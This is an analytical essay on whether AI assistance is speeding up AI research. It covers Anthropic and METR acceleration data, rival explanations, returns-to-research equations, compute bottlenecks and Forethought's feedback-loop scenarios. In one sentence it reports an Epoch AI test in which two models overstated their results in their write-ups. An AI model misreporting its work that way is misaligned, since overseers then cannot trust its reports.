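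In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, arguing that its results provided little evidence about risk because of the small sample, coarse questions and Anthropic's framing. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. In the early-2025 trial that Kwa used, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

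The tools have improved greatly since then, and a negative effect is hard to imagine today. But the size of the reported benefit depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because many of the extra tasks they finish aren't worth much. If Anthropic's staff were thinking mainly of speed when they answered 12x, their answers don't confirm Cotra's estimate of effective labour.

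### Did Anthropic scale up reinforcement learning late?

The strongest rival explanation comes from nostalgebraist, who suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025, as it had caused OpenAI's in 2024. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because they weren't good enough then. If Anthropic's speed-up had the same cause, AI assistance may have contributed little to it.

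Unlike the feedback story, this explanation also accounts for why the best models aren't improving four times as fast as in 2023. They should be if reinforcement learning had doubled the pace of the whole frontier in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so after its own speedup it caught up and took the lead.

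The timing supports nostalgebraist's view for the first few months. AECI began to rise faster in October 2025, but each person at Anthropic was contributing only 2.5 times as much code that quarter. Under Kwa's formula, that implies a research uplift of 1.6x, which under Cotra's formula would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.15. New tools also take time to affect finished models, because researchers have to learn to use them and then complete a training run. METR also thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

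By the second quarter of 2026, the same calculation gives an overall speed-up of about 1.4x. That is too small to explain progress at nearly twice its old rate, so either something else must have kept progress that fast or AI must have been helping with much more than code. METR's position requires AI assistance to have grown enough to replace the original cause as it faded. That timing would be a coincidence, but not an unlikely one, since growth in reinforcement learning has to slow once it catches up with the rest of training. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that this limit would slow progress in 2026 or 2027. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training is now so high that it may be impossible to double again.

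METR says it has reasons to credit AI with most of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted them. METR saw how much compute went into each kind of training and is confident that training compute didn't accelerate. This counts against some versions of the rival explanation. But moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning might make capabilities improve faster without changing the total.

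### Other lines through the same points

The AECI chart has few points and wide error bars, so the choice of curve matters. Mowshowitz says that if the chart included only public models, it could reasonably be read as a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Mythos is a larger class of model than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest, and a one-off increase in size could have produced such a jump. The unreleased models rule out that reading because they keep improving quickly after the jump. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

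But there could have been both a jump and a smaller acceleration. dprkay fitted a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the one before, which matched the data quite well. When dprkay started the steeper line ten weeks later, to give Anthropic's researchers time to benefit from Mythos, it was 1.69 times as steep. dprkay's best guess was that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had only recently reached 2x.

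That last interpretation would be the most worrying, because it means the acceleration is itself growing. It is also the hardest to confirm. We would expect a feedback loop to produce a series of lines, each a little steeper than the last, but with so few models this pattern could easily be noise.

Another of dprkay's charts shows the Opus models improving by 35 points a year and the larger Mythos models by 27 to 29. Opus is probably improving faster partly because of distillation from Mythos. The smaller models can't keep gaining on the larger ones for long, so part of the recent improvement in Opus may be a temporary catch-up.

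### Computing power for experiments

Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing power. METR excluded an acceleration in training compute, but that is different from the compute researchers use to test ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments when its researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test.

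Tadepalli uses a formula from Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than compute:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Suppose that the speed of software progress doubles. If R&D compute has stayed on its old trend, labour must have risen 3.5-fold. But if R&D compute has also risen to twice its trend, labour need only have doubled, and the extra chips account for more than two-fifths of the speed-up. Tadepalli estimates that counting the growth in R&D compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to under half.

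The calculation infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do. The company's total spending on compute has been growing about 4x a year, but the published totals don't show whether spending on experiments started growing faster after October 2025. The extra chips also may not be a separate cause. If Anthropic bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive, or with revenue from better models, they are part of a wider feedback loop, although one that can run only as fast as data centres are built.

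### What other labs report

If AI tools had nearly doubled progress at Anthropic, other companies with similar tools should have sped up too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

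Doubling the success rate in seven months is rapid progress, but people still have to finish or redo about half of these tasks, which are much shorter than the week-long ones that GPT-6 Astra can complete in METR's tests. The gap is wider at an 80% success rate, where the ratios in Naam imply that the models at OpenAI can handle tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, and those at Google about nine minutes.

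*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's figures count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI researchers' use of AI had risen about tenfold since July, and lines of code per contributor had grown similarly. A naive reading would suggest an eightfold gain in productivity, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If Anthropic had accelerated 2x, Grendel1209 would have expected to see a similar speedup at OpenAI, unless OpenAI was pursuing an entirely different strategy.

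The flat number of experiments fits the idea that computing power limits research. If every chip is already busy, researchers who write code ten times as fast still can't run ten times as many experiments. They could run larger or better-chosen ones, so progress could speed up even if the number stayed the same. Anthropic may also be ahead in applying AI to its own work. Even so, these data support a modest acceleration at OpenAI better than a large one.

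Google DeepMind reported even less effect in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

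But the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind leader, said in an interview covered by The News International that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The situation could have changed in a few weeks, but an interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured index. AI can also be a major factor in a company's progress without speeding it up, if it only offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

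### Can models make the discoveries themselves?

Direct tests suggest AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to try. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that humans had developed and the models had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

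Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found the same division of abilities in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

These tests gave the models no human partner, so they are a poor guide to how much AI helps a good researcher. Someone who already knows what to try may gain a great deal from an agent that can build it overnight. But the results make a tenfold uplift harder to believe, since it would require large gains in the work the models did worst. They are more compatible with Kwa's 2.5x.

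The rate of discovery can change suddenly, as it recently has in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. An increase that large would remain under any plausible trend line, so AI can now make important discoveries much faster than people alone did.

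AI research may not follow as quickly, because its ideas take more computing power to check. A computer can verify a formal proof with little computation, so a model can discard thousands of failed attempts. A lab has to train models with a new training method to find out whether it works, and some methods show their value only at a scale where each attempt uses a large share of the company's chips. The effect of better AI on its own development therefore depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

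## Is the feedback strong enough to keep progress accelerating?

Faster research doesn't have to lead to an intelligence explosion. Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace could settle at its new level, or fall back as good ideas become harder to find. It keeps rising only if each improvement in AI adds more to research than the next improvement requires. Growth economists have a standard equation for this problem. In its simplest form, the answer depends on r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

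### The condition

The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones (1995). If A is the efficiency of AI software and E is research effort, then

dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For any β above zero, a fixed number of human researchers would produce ever slower percentage growth.

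AI changes this because better software can enlarge the workforce. Suppose that AI can do all of the research and that the stock of chips is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δk^λ × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if r = λ ÷ β is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

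With no penalty for parallel work (λ = 1), efficiency is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power r. If r is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/1.5), or 1.59, times as much work as the last. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the job takes 1.59 ÷ 2, or 0.79, times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and therefore 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the next ones go like this:

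| Doubling | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| Second | 79 days | 100 days | 135 days |
| Third | 63 days | 100 days | 181 days |
| Fourth | 50 days | 100 days | 244 days |
| Fifth | 40 days | 100 days | 328 days |
| First ten in total | 1.2 years | 2.7 years | 14.6 years |

When r is 1.5, the equation predicts infinitely many doublings within 485 days. Ten doublings are already a thousandfold gain, so the equation has to fail before then. When r is below 1, progress slows, but it can still be fast. With an r of 0.7, efficiency grows eightfold in the first 14 months.

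### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has yet observed fully automated research, so the estimates come from human research. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates,

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

with both rates on a logarithmic scale. Moore's law shows how this works. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. That sounds discouraging. But an 18-fold increase over some four decades is only about 7% a year, while density grew 41% a year, so r was about 5. Forethought gives similar estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, though it warns that they may be too high. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find while r stays well above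 1.

The hardware figures count all research spending, including equipment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that r would be lower if only the number of researchers grew, as would happen if AI researchers multiplied while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

For software, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r in several fields in 2024, and Ho and Parker Whitfill published new estimates for AI in 2025. Forethought and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, report these results:

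| Software | Published | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2024 | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 2024 | 1.1 | |
| Computer vision | 2024 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2024 | 1.6 | |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 2024 | 3.5 | |
| Computer vision | 2025 | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Language models | 2025 | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |

(The ranges are 90% intervals, except for chess, where it is 95%.)

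Most of the central estimates are above 1, and the one for language models is the most relevant. But most of the ranges include 1, and the 2025 interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* works out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would mean if they held after full automation. The averages across their three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast in about a year and a half. However, a λ of 1.40 implies that twice as many researchers working at the same time would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume less than twice as fast. The timing depends on λ as well as r. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take almost two years, which is still very quick.

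### The case for a software explosion

The best-known argument that r is high enough comes from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought. They start from the estimates for AI fields, which are mostly a little above 1, and argue that these leave out two kinds of progress. The first is progress in later training stages, tools and the speed at which models run, which multiplies the gains from better training and could raise r by up to a factor of two. The second is new abilities, as opposed to old ones achieved with less compute, which might double r again. Their best guess for r is therefore 1 to 4.

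Eth and Davidson then cut their range for r to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while hardware was growing quickly. Researchers could run more and larger experiments every year, and each new scale of computing put new, easy discoveries within reach. With fixed hardware, neither would continue. If much of the past gain came from algorithms that help only at larger scales, r would fall further. They conclude that accelerating software progress is "at least decently likely" once AI can do all the research, but say that we can't be confident either way.

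Training time is another obstacle, and the one Ord emphasises. If each new generation needs months of training, the loop can't run faster than that. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. This works only while there are large gains to divide, so it mostly delays the problem.

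### How fast and how far?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) turns this argument into a simulation. It begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The stock of chips stays fixed. Three uncertain quantities then decide the outcome:

| Quantity | Range | Median |
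|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2x–32x | 8x |
| r when automation begins | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | a factor of 10^6–10^16 | |

The values of r allow for limited computing power for experiments and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. How much room is left for improvement is largely guesswork, based partly on an estimate that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the efficiency of human learning.

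The simulation gives about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are years of total progress at recent rates. In the model, software accounts for half of that progress, so three years of total progress equals six years of software progress.

The 60% includes cases where progress speeds up but does not keep accelerating, so it is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. An eightfold speed-up that held steady for a year would deliver eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. The ten-year outcome is a better test of the feedback because it requires software to progress 20 times as fast on average, well above the median starting speed. The authors "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

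### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The main objection is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Better software can increase the number of researchers but not the number of chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, a lab can make up for a shortage of chips with more thought, but if it is low, extra researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish.

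Suppose that researchers and experiments initially matter equally, and that a lab gets many more researchers but no more chips:

| Researchers | Research effort, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
| 100x | 1.98x | 10x | 30x |
| 1,000x | 1.998x | 32x | 266x |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could at most double research effort. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show how the condition for an explosion depends on the elasticity. If it is above 1, r above 1 is enough. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the work must exceed 1. If it is below 1, software progress can't keep accelerating unless ideas get easier to find as technology advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

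Even the middle case lowers r substantially. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of what AI labs spend on research, which leaves one-third for labour. Multiplying r by a third reduces their estimate for language models from 1.9 to 0.6, and leaves their estimates for the other fields below 1 too.

AI researchers' impressions suggest a weaker bottleneck. In interviews for the AI 2027 scenario, which Forethought cites, they guessed that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them by 40%. In the same kind of equation, that would give computing power a weight of only 0.22 and leave r for language models at about 1.5. So whether r is above or below 1 depends on whether the weight is estimated from spending data or from interviews.

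Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. An elasticity of 2 means that if the relative price of computing power falls by 1%, labs use 2% more of it per researcher. Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labs can easily substitute computing power for researchers, or researchers for computing power.

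They then counted experiments near the size of the largest training runs instead of raw operations, because a useful experiment may have to get larger as the best models do. This one change lowered the estimate to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

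The two answers differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Either way, labs were spending a growing share of their money on computing power. If they did so because prices were falling, they were substituting chips for people, but if they did so despite rising prices, they couldn't do without the experiments.

The data can't settle which description is right. There are only 27 observations, and the authors had to assume that every lab's research computing was always a third of its training computing. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it makes the number of large experiments constant. It may also be far from the true ratio, since Epoch AI has estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went into final training runs.

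### Ways around the bottleneck

Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a model the size of GPT-3 could one day be trained on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments on that scale.

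But Whitfill and Wu identify a limit to both replies. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, progress depends on how many near-frontier runs a lab could do with its research computing power. Better algorithms don't change that number, because they make research and training more efficient by the same factor. Learning to extrapolate from runs a thousand times smaller would let a lab do a thousand times as many useful experiments, but that would be a one-time gain. To keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to get better and better at extrapolating.

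Abundant AI labour could also help a lab use its computing power more efficiently. AIs could check the code for bugs before each run, think harder about which ideas to test, and stop each run once the result was clear. They could also work on prompts and on tools around a finished model, which takes relatively little computing power. The savings could be large, and might let a lab speed up considerably with a fixed number of chips. It is much less certain that they could continue through many doublings, since a lab can't save more computing power than it wastes.

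### Weak data and a stretched equation

Ho and Whitfill don't think anyone should put much trust in the existing estimates of r, including their own. They measured research effort by counting the people who publish papers in a field, but language models owe a lot to other fields. The Transformer, for instance, connects its layers in a way that draws heavily on computer vision research. Counting only papers about language omits that research, while counting every computer vision paper would include much that has nothing to do with language models. Data from AI companies have a similar gap, because the companies also use ideas from universities.

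If the number of researchers missing from the data grew more slowly than the number included, total effort grew more slowly than the estimates assume, and the true r is higher than estimated. Measurements of output could bias estimates of r in either direction, since they usually give only an average rate of algorithmic progress over many years.

The equation may also not apply. Economists developed it for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply research effort many times within months. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, but real researchers have to wait for results, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ord also shows that small changes to the equation can change the growth it predicts. If dA/dt is proportional to A × log A, growth is faster than exponential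 but never becomes infinite, which the standard equation can't produce for any value of r.

Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. One would measure separately the gains from better data and from better algorithms, which Patel and Han have since begun to do with small models. Another would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. This would address the central disagreement most directly, because it would show what similar researchers achieve with fewer chips. A third would test how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. It is the hardest to do properly, because only a few companies can afford frontier-scale runs.

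### More researchers or better ones?

The derivation of r treats better software as a larger workforce. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because it describes more AI researchers of the same ability. But Tadepalli points out that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His model separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI has already mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

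For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a given task falls 2.5x a year, while the research workforce grows about 2.4x. The return is therefore 1.07, barely above the threshold. It depends heavily on the rate of software progress, which is itself very uncertain:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return, if the workforce grows 2.4x a year |
|---|---|
| 1.5x (small-scale experiments) | 0.5 |
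| 2.5x (Tadepalli) | 1.07 |
| 3x (published language models) | 1.3 |
| 10x (Ho's best guess for all stages of training) | 2.7 |

He measures capability by METR's time horizons. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60% of the work that still needs people. He credits software with 46% of the growth in horizons and gets a return of 3.45, which would stay above 1 if any one input were changed to the least favourable value he considers. However, the estimate assumes that an AI lab's work resembles METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. If the last human tasks are difficult because they require judgement rather than because they take long, longer horizons won't automate them as quickly.

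Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it can't be used to answer the main objection. Its more useful result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

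### Is the loop strong enough now?

All of these estimates concern what would happen after AI took over most or all of research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do much of the work. They trace it round the loop: research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

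r × (gain in capability from better algorithms) × (gain in research effort from capability) > 1

They set r at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have grown around 3x a year. They measure capability with ECI, which has risen by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubled, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises it by the same amount. With r at 1, a 4.5-point gain has to roughly double research effort to keep progress accelerating, so each point has to add about 15%.

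The best available figure is lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when coding tools had no clear benefit for researchers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. That is a compounding gain of 9% per point, so the authors conclude that the loop was probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

Even 9% is probably too high, because the fourfold figure is self-reported and applies only to labour, which is one part of research effort. If labour counts for half, a fourfold uplift doubles research effort, and each point adds 4%. On the same assumption, Cotra's later estimate of a tenfold uplift would give about 7% per point over the same 16 points, and less if the models had improved further by then.

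But the conclusion is sensitive to r. If r is 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, each point needs to add only 8%, so the 9% figure would be just enough. If r is 0.6, the threshold rises to about 26%. An average over 16 points could also hide a rising trend. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest points may be worth much more than the earlier ones.

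In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, called the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee an intelligence explosion either. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing power at all, training would become only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect the largest gains where checking an idea takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

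In a METR test on the NanoGPT speedrun, AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about AI in general. Still, it suggests that estimates of r from human research may be too high for today's agents.

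### If r falls as limits approach

No software can improve forever on fixed hardware, so r must eventually fall below 1 and reach zero at the limit. Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability. The earlier AI takes over research, the more improvement is likely to remain, and the better the chance that r is still above 1.

Forethought's simulation assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency. If r starts at its median of 1.2, it reaches 1 after a sixth of the doublings available before the limit. Acceleration would end after a tenfold gain in efficiency if the limit is a factor of 10^6 away, or about a 460-fold gain if it is 10^16 away. By that point, the feedback would have made progress only 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as at the start, even with no penalty for parallel work. Most of the speed in this median case comes from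 the initial eightfold jump.

A falling r would therefore change the most dramatic findings most. The projection that reaches infinity in 485 days would no longer hold. A tenfold acceleration in a year and a half, or ten years of progress in one year, would be unlikely unless r starts well above 1 or the limits are very distant. Three years of progress in one year depends much less on these conditions, because a large initial speed-up could achieve it before r had fallen far. The estimate that today's loop is too weak would hardly change, since it concerns only the present strength of the feedback.

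## Would hardware and software speed up at the same time?

The condition r > 1 describes AI systems improving software on a fixed stock of chips. But AI could also design better chips, and robots could eventually build them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and the tools around a model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories and supply the raw materials.

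| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI must take over | All research at AI companies | All research at chip companies | All labour for building and running chip factories |
| Main delay | About 3 months to train a new model | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | Years to build new factories |
| Doublings of output when inputs double | About 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | About 5, but fewer for research labour alone | 1 or more |
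| Chance that this loop alone would keep accelerating | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Room for growth in effective compute | 10^12 | 10^6 | 10^5 |

These probabilities are Forethought's very rough judgements. Forethought assumes that AI has taken over all the relevant work and that nothing, such as regulation or war, gets in the way.

The evidence on diminishing returns differs for each loop. Estimates for software come from a few short and noisy records, while those for chip technology come from decades of data. There is no such data for chip production, only an argument. If robots can do all the work, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, so output at least keeps pace with inputs. Any improvement in the robots makes growth faster than exponential. Scarce raw materials could weaken this loop, although Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for such shortages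 in the past.

So the loop that could start soonest is also the one most likely to fade.

### Why the loops would start in sequence

Suppose that AI became able to do all three kinds of work on the same day. For illustration, let a software improvement take three months to reach a working model, a better chip take a year and a new factory take three years:

| Months later | Software | Chips | Factories |
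|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | First improved model | In development | Under construction |
| 12 | Fourth | First improved chips | Under construction |
| 24 | Eighth | Second | Under construction |
| 36 | Twelfth | Third | First new factories open |

If each round of improvement doubled what it improved, after three years software would be 4,096 times as efficient and chips eight times as fast, while the number of factories would only just have doubled. Diminishing returns would shrink the software figure, perhaps greatly, but it starts out far larger than the other two.

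Better chips also take time to have their full effect because they don't speed up the chips already running. At recent growth rates, the latest year's chips make up about 60% of installed computing power, so doubling their speed would raise the total to only 1.6 times what it would otherwise have been.

AI is unlikely to take over all three kinds of work at once. AI companies can watch their own researchers work and generate training data from them. Chip research is harder to automate because specialists pass much of their knowledge directly to apprentices, the tasks are more varied, and many experiments have to happen in a laboratory. Automating factories requires capable robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly. AI could therefore learn software research first, chip research second and factory work last, which is also the order of the delays from shortest to longest.

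The boundaries between the loops are not sharp. Some improvements to a finished model take days. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design straight away, whereas ASML has to build and install an improved machine before a factory can use it. The delays could also shrink if AI found faster ways to build factories.

### When one loop slows down

An acceleration in software that faded could start again once the chip loops were running. More chips would relieve the shortage of computing power for experiments, which is the main objection to a software-only explosion. The loops also strengthen each other. If software efficiency grows as cumulative research to the power r₁, and chip performance as cumulative research to the power r₂, the amount of research AI can do grows with their product:

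research per year ∝ (cumulative research)^(r₁ + r₂)

If we ignore delays, progress accelerates when the sum of the two loops' returns, r₁ + r₂, is above 1. With returns of 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, each loop would fade on its own, but together they would accelerate. This helps explain why Forethought gives software and chip technology together a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three loops a 90% chance.

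Forethought describes three plausible scenarios. In the rapid one, software alone improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in the chip loops before progress slows. In the bumpy one, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and the chip loops revive progress later. In the gradual one, progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and doesn't accelerate until robots are building factories. A slowdown after a burst of software progress would therefore not show that the explosion was over, though the next burst could be years away.

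Growth in computing power could also slow before AI has automated research, and some forecasters expect it to slow after about 2028. Suppose that growth in training compute fell from 4x to 1.5x a year. To keep effective compute growing 12x a year, algorithms would have to improve 8x a year instead of 3x, which is 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. AI could then nearly double the pace of algorithmic research without making overall progress any faster. If AI takes over research in 2027, the stock of chips will still be growing quickly, but if that takes until the 2030s, much of AI's help may go into replacing growth that used to come from hardware.

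### AI in chip design and manufacturing

AI already does some chip design. Google has used reinforcement learning since about 2020 to arrange components on its TPU chips, although outside researchers have disputed how much this improves on existing design software. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test code, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming TPU. These contributions are useful, but they cover a small part of chip design, let alone the invention of new manufacturing methods.

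AI systems have not visibly sped up hardware progress. The performance per dollar of AI chips has stayed close to the pace of Moore's law. This is weak evidence about the latest AI systems, though, because engineers designed most of the chips on sale in 2026 before coding agents became very useful. If the chip technology loop has started, it will appear in price data at least a year later.

AI can also get more out of existing chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says AI companies have for years used AI models to make the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). This belongs to the software loop because it requires no new chips.

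The production loop is much further off. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Robots would need far more skill to build a chip factory.

### From trends to dates

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed attempt to turn these trends into dates. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, but its members' median forecasts were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the co-authors, suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

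The group forecasts several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher meets a higher standard, in that the company would rather rely on it alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

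The group's median dates changed a lot within a year:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

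The first row reflects a new model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The April forecasts moved earlier mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimates of how long those horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

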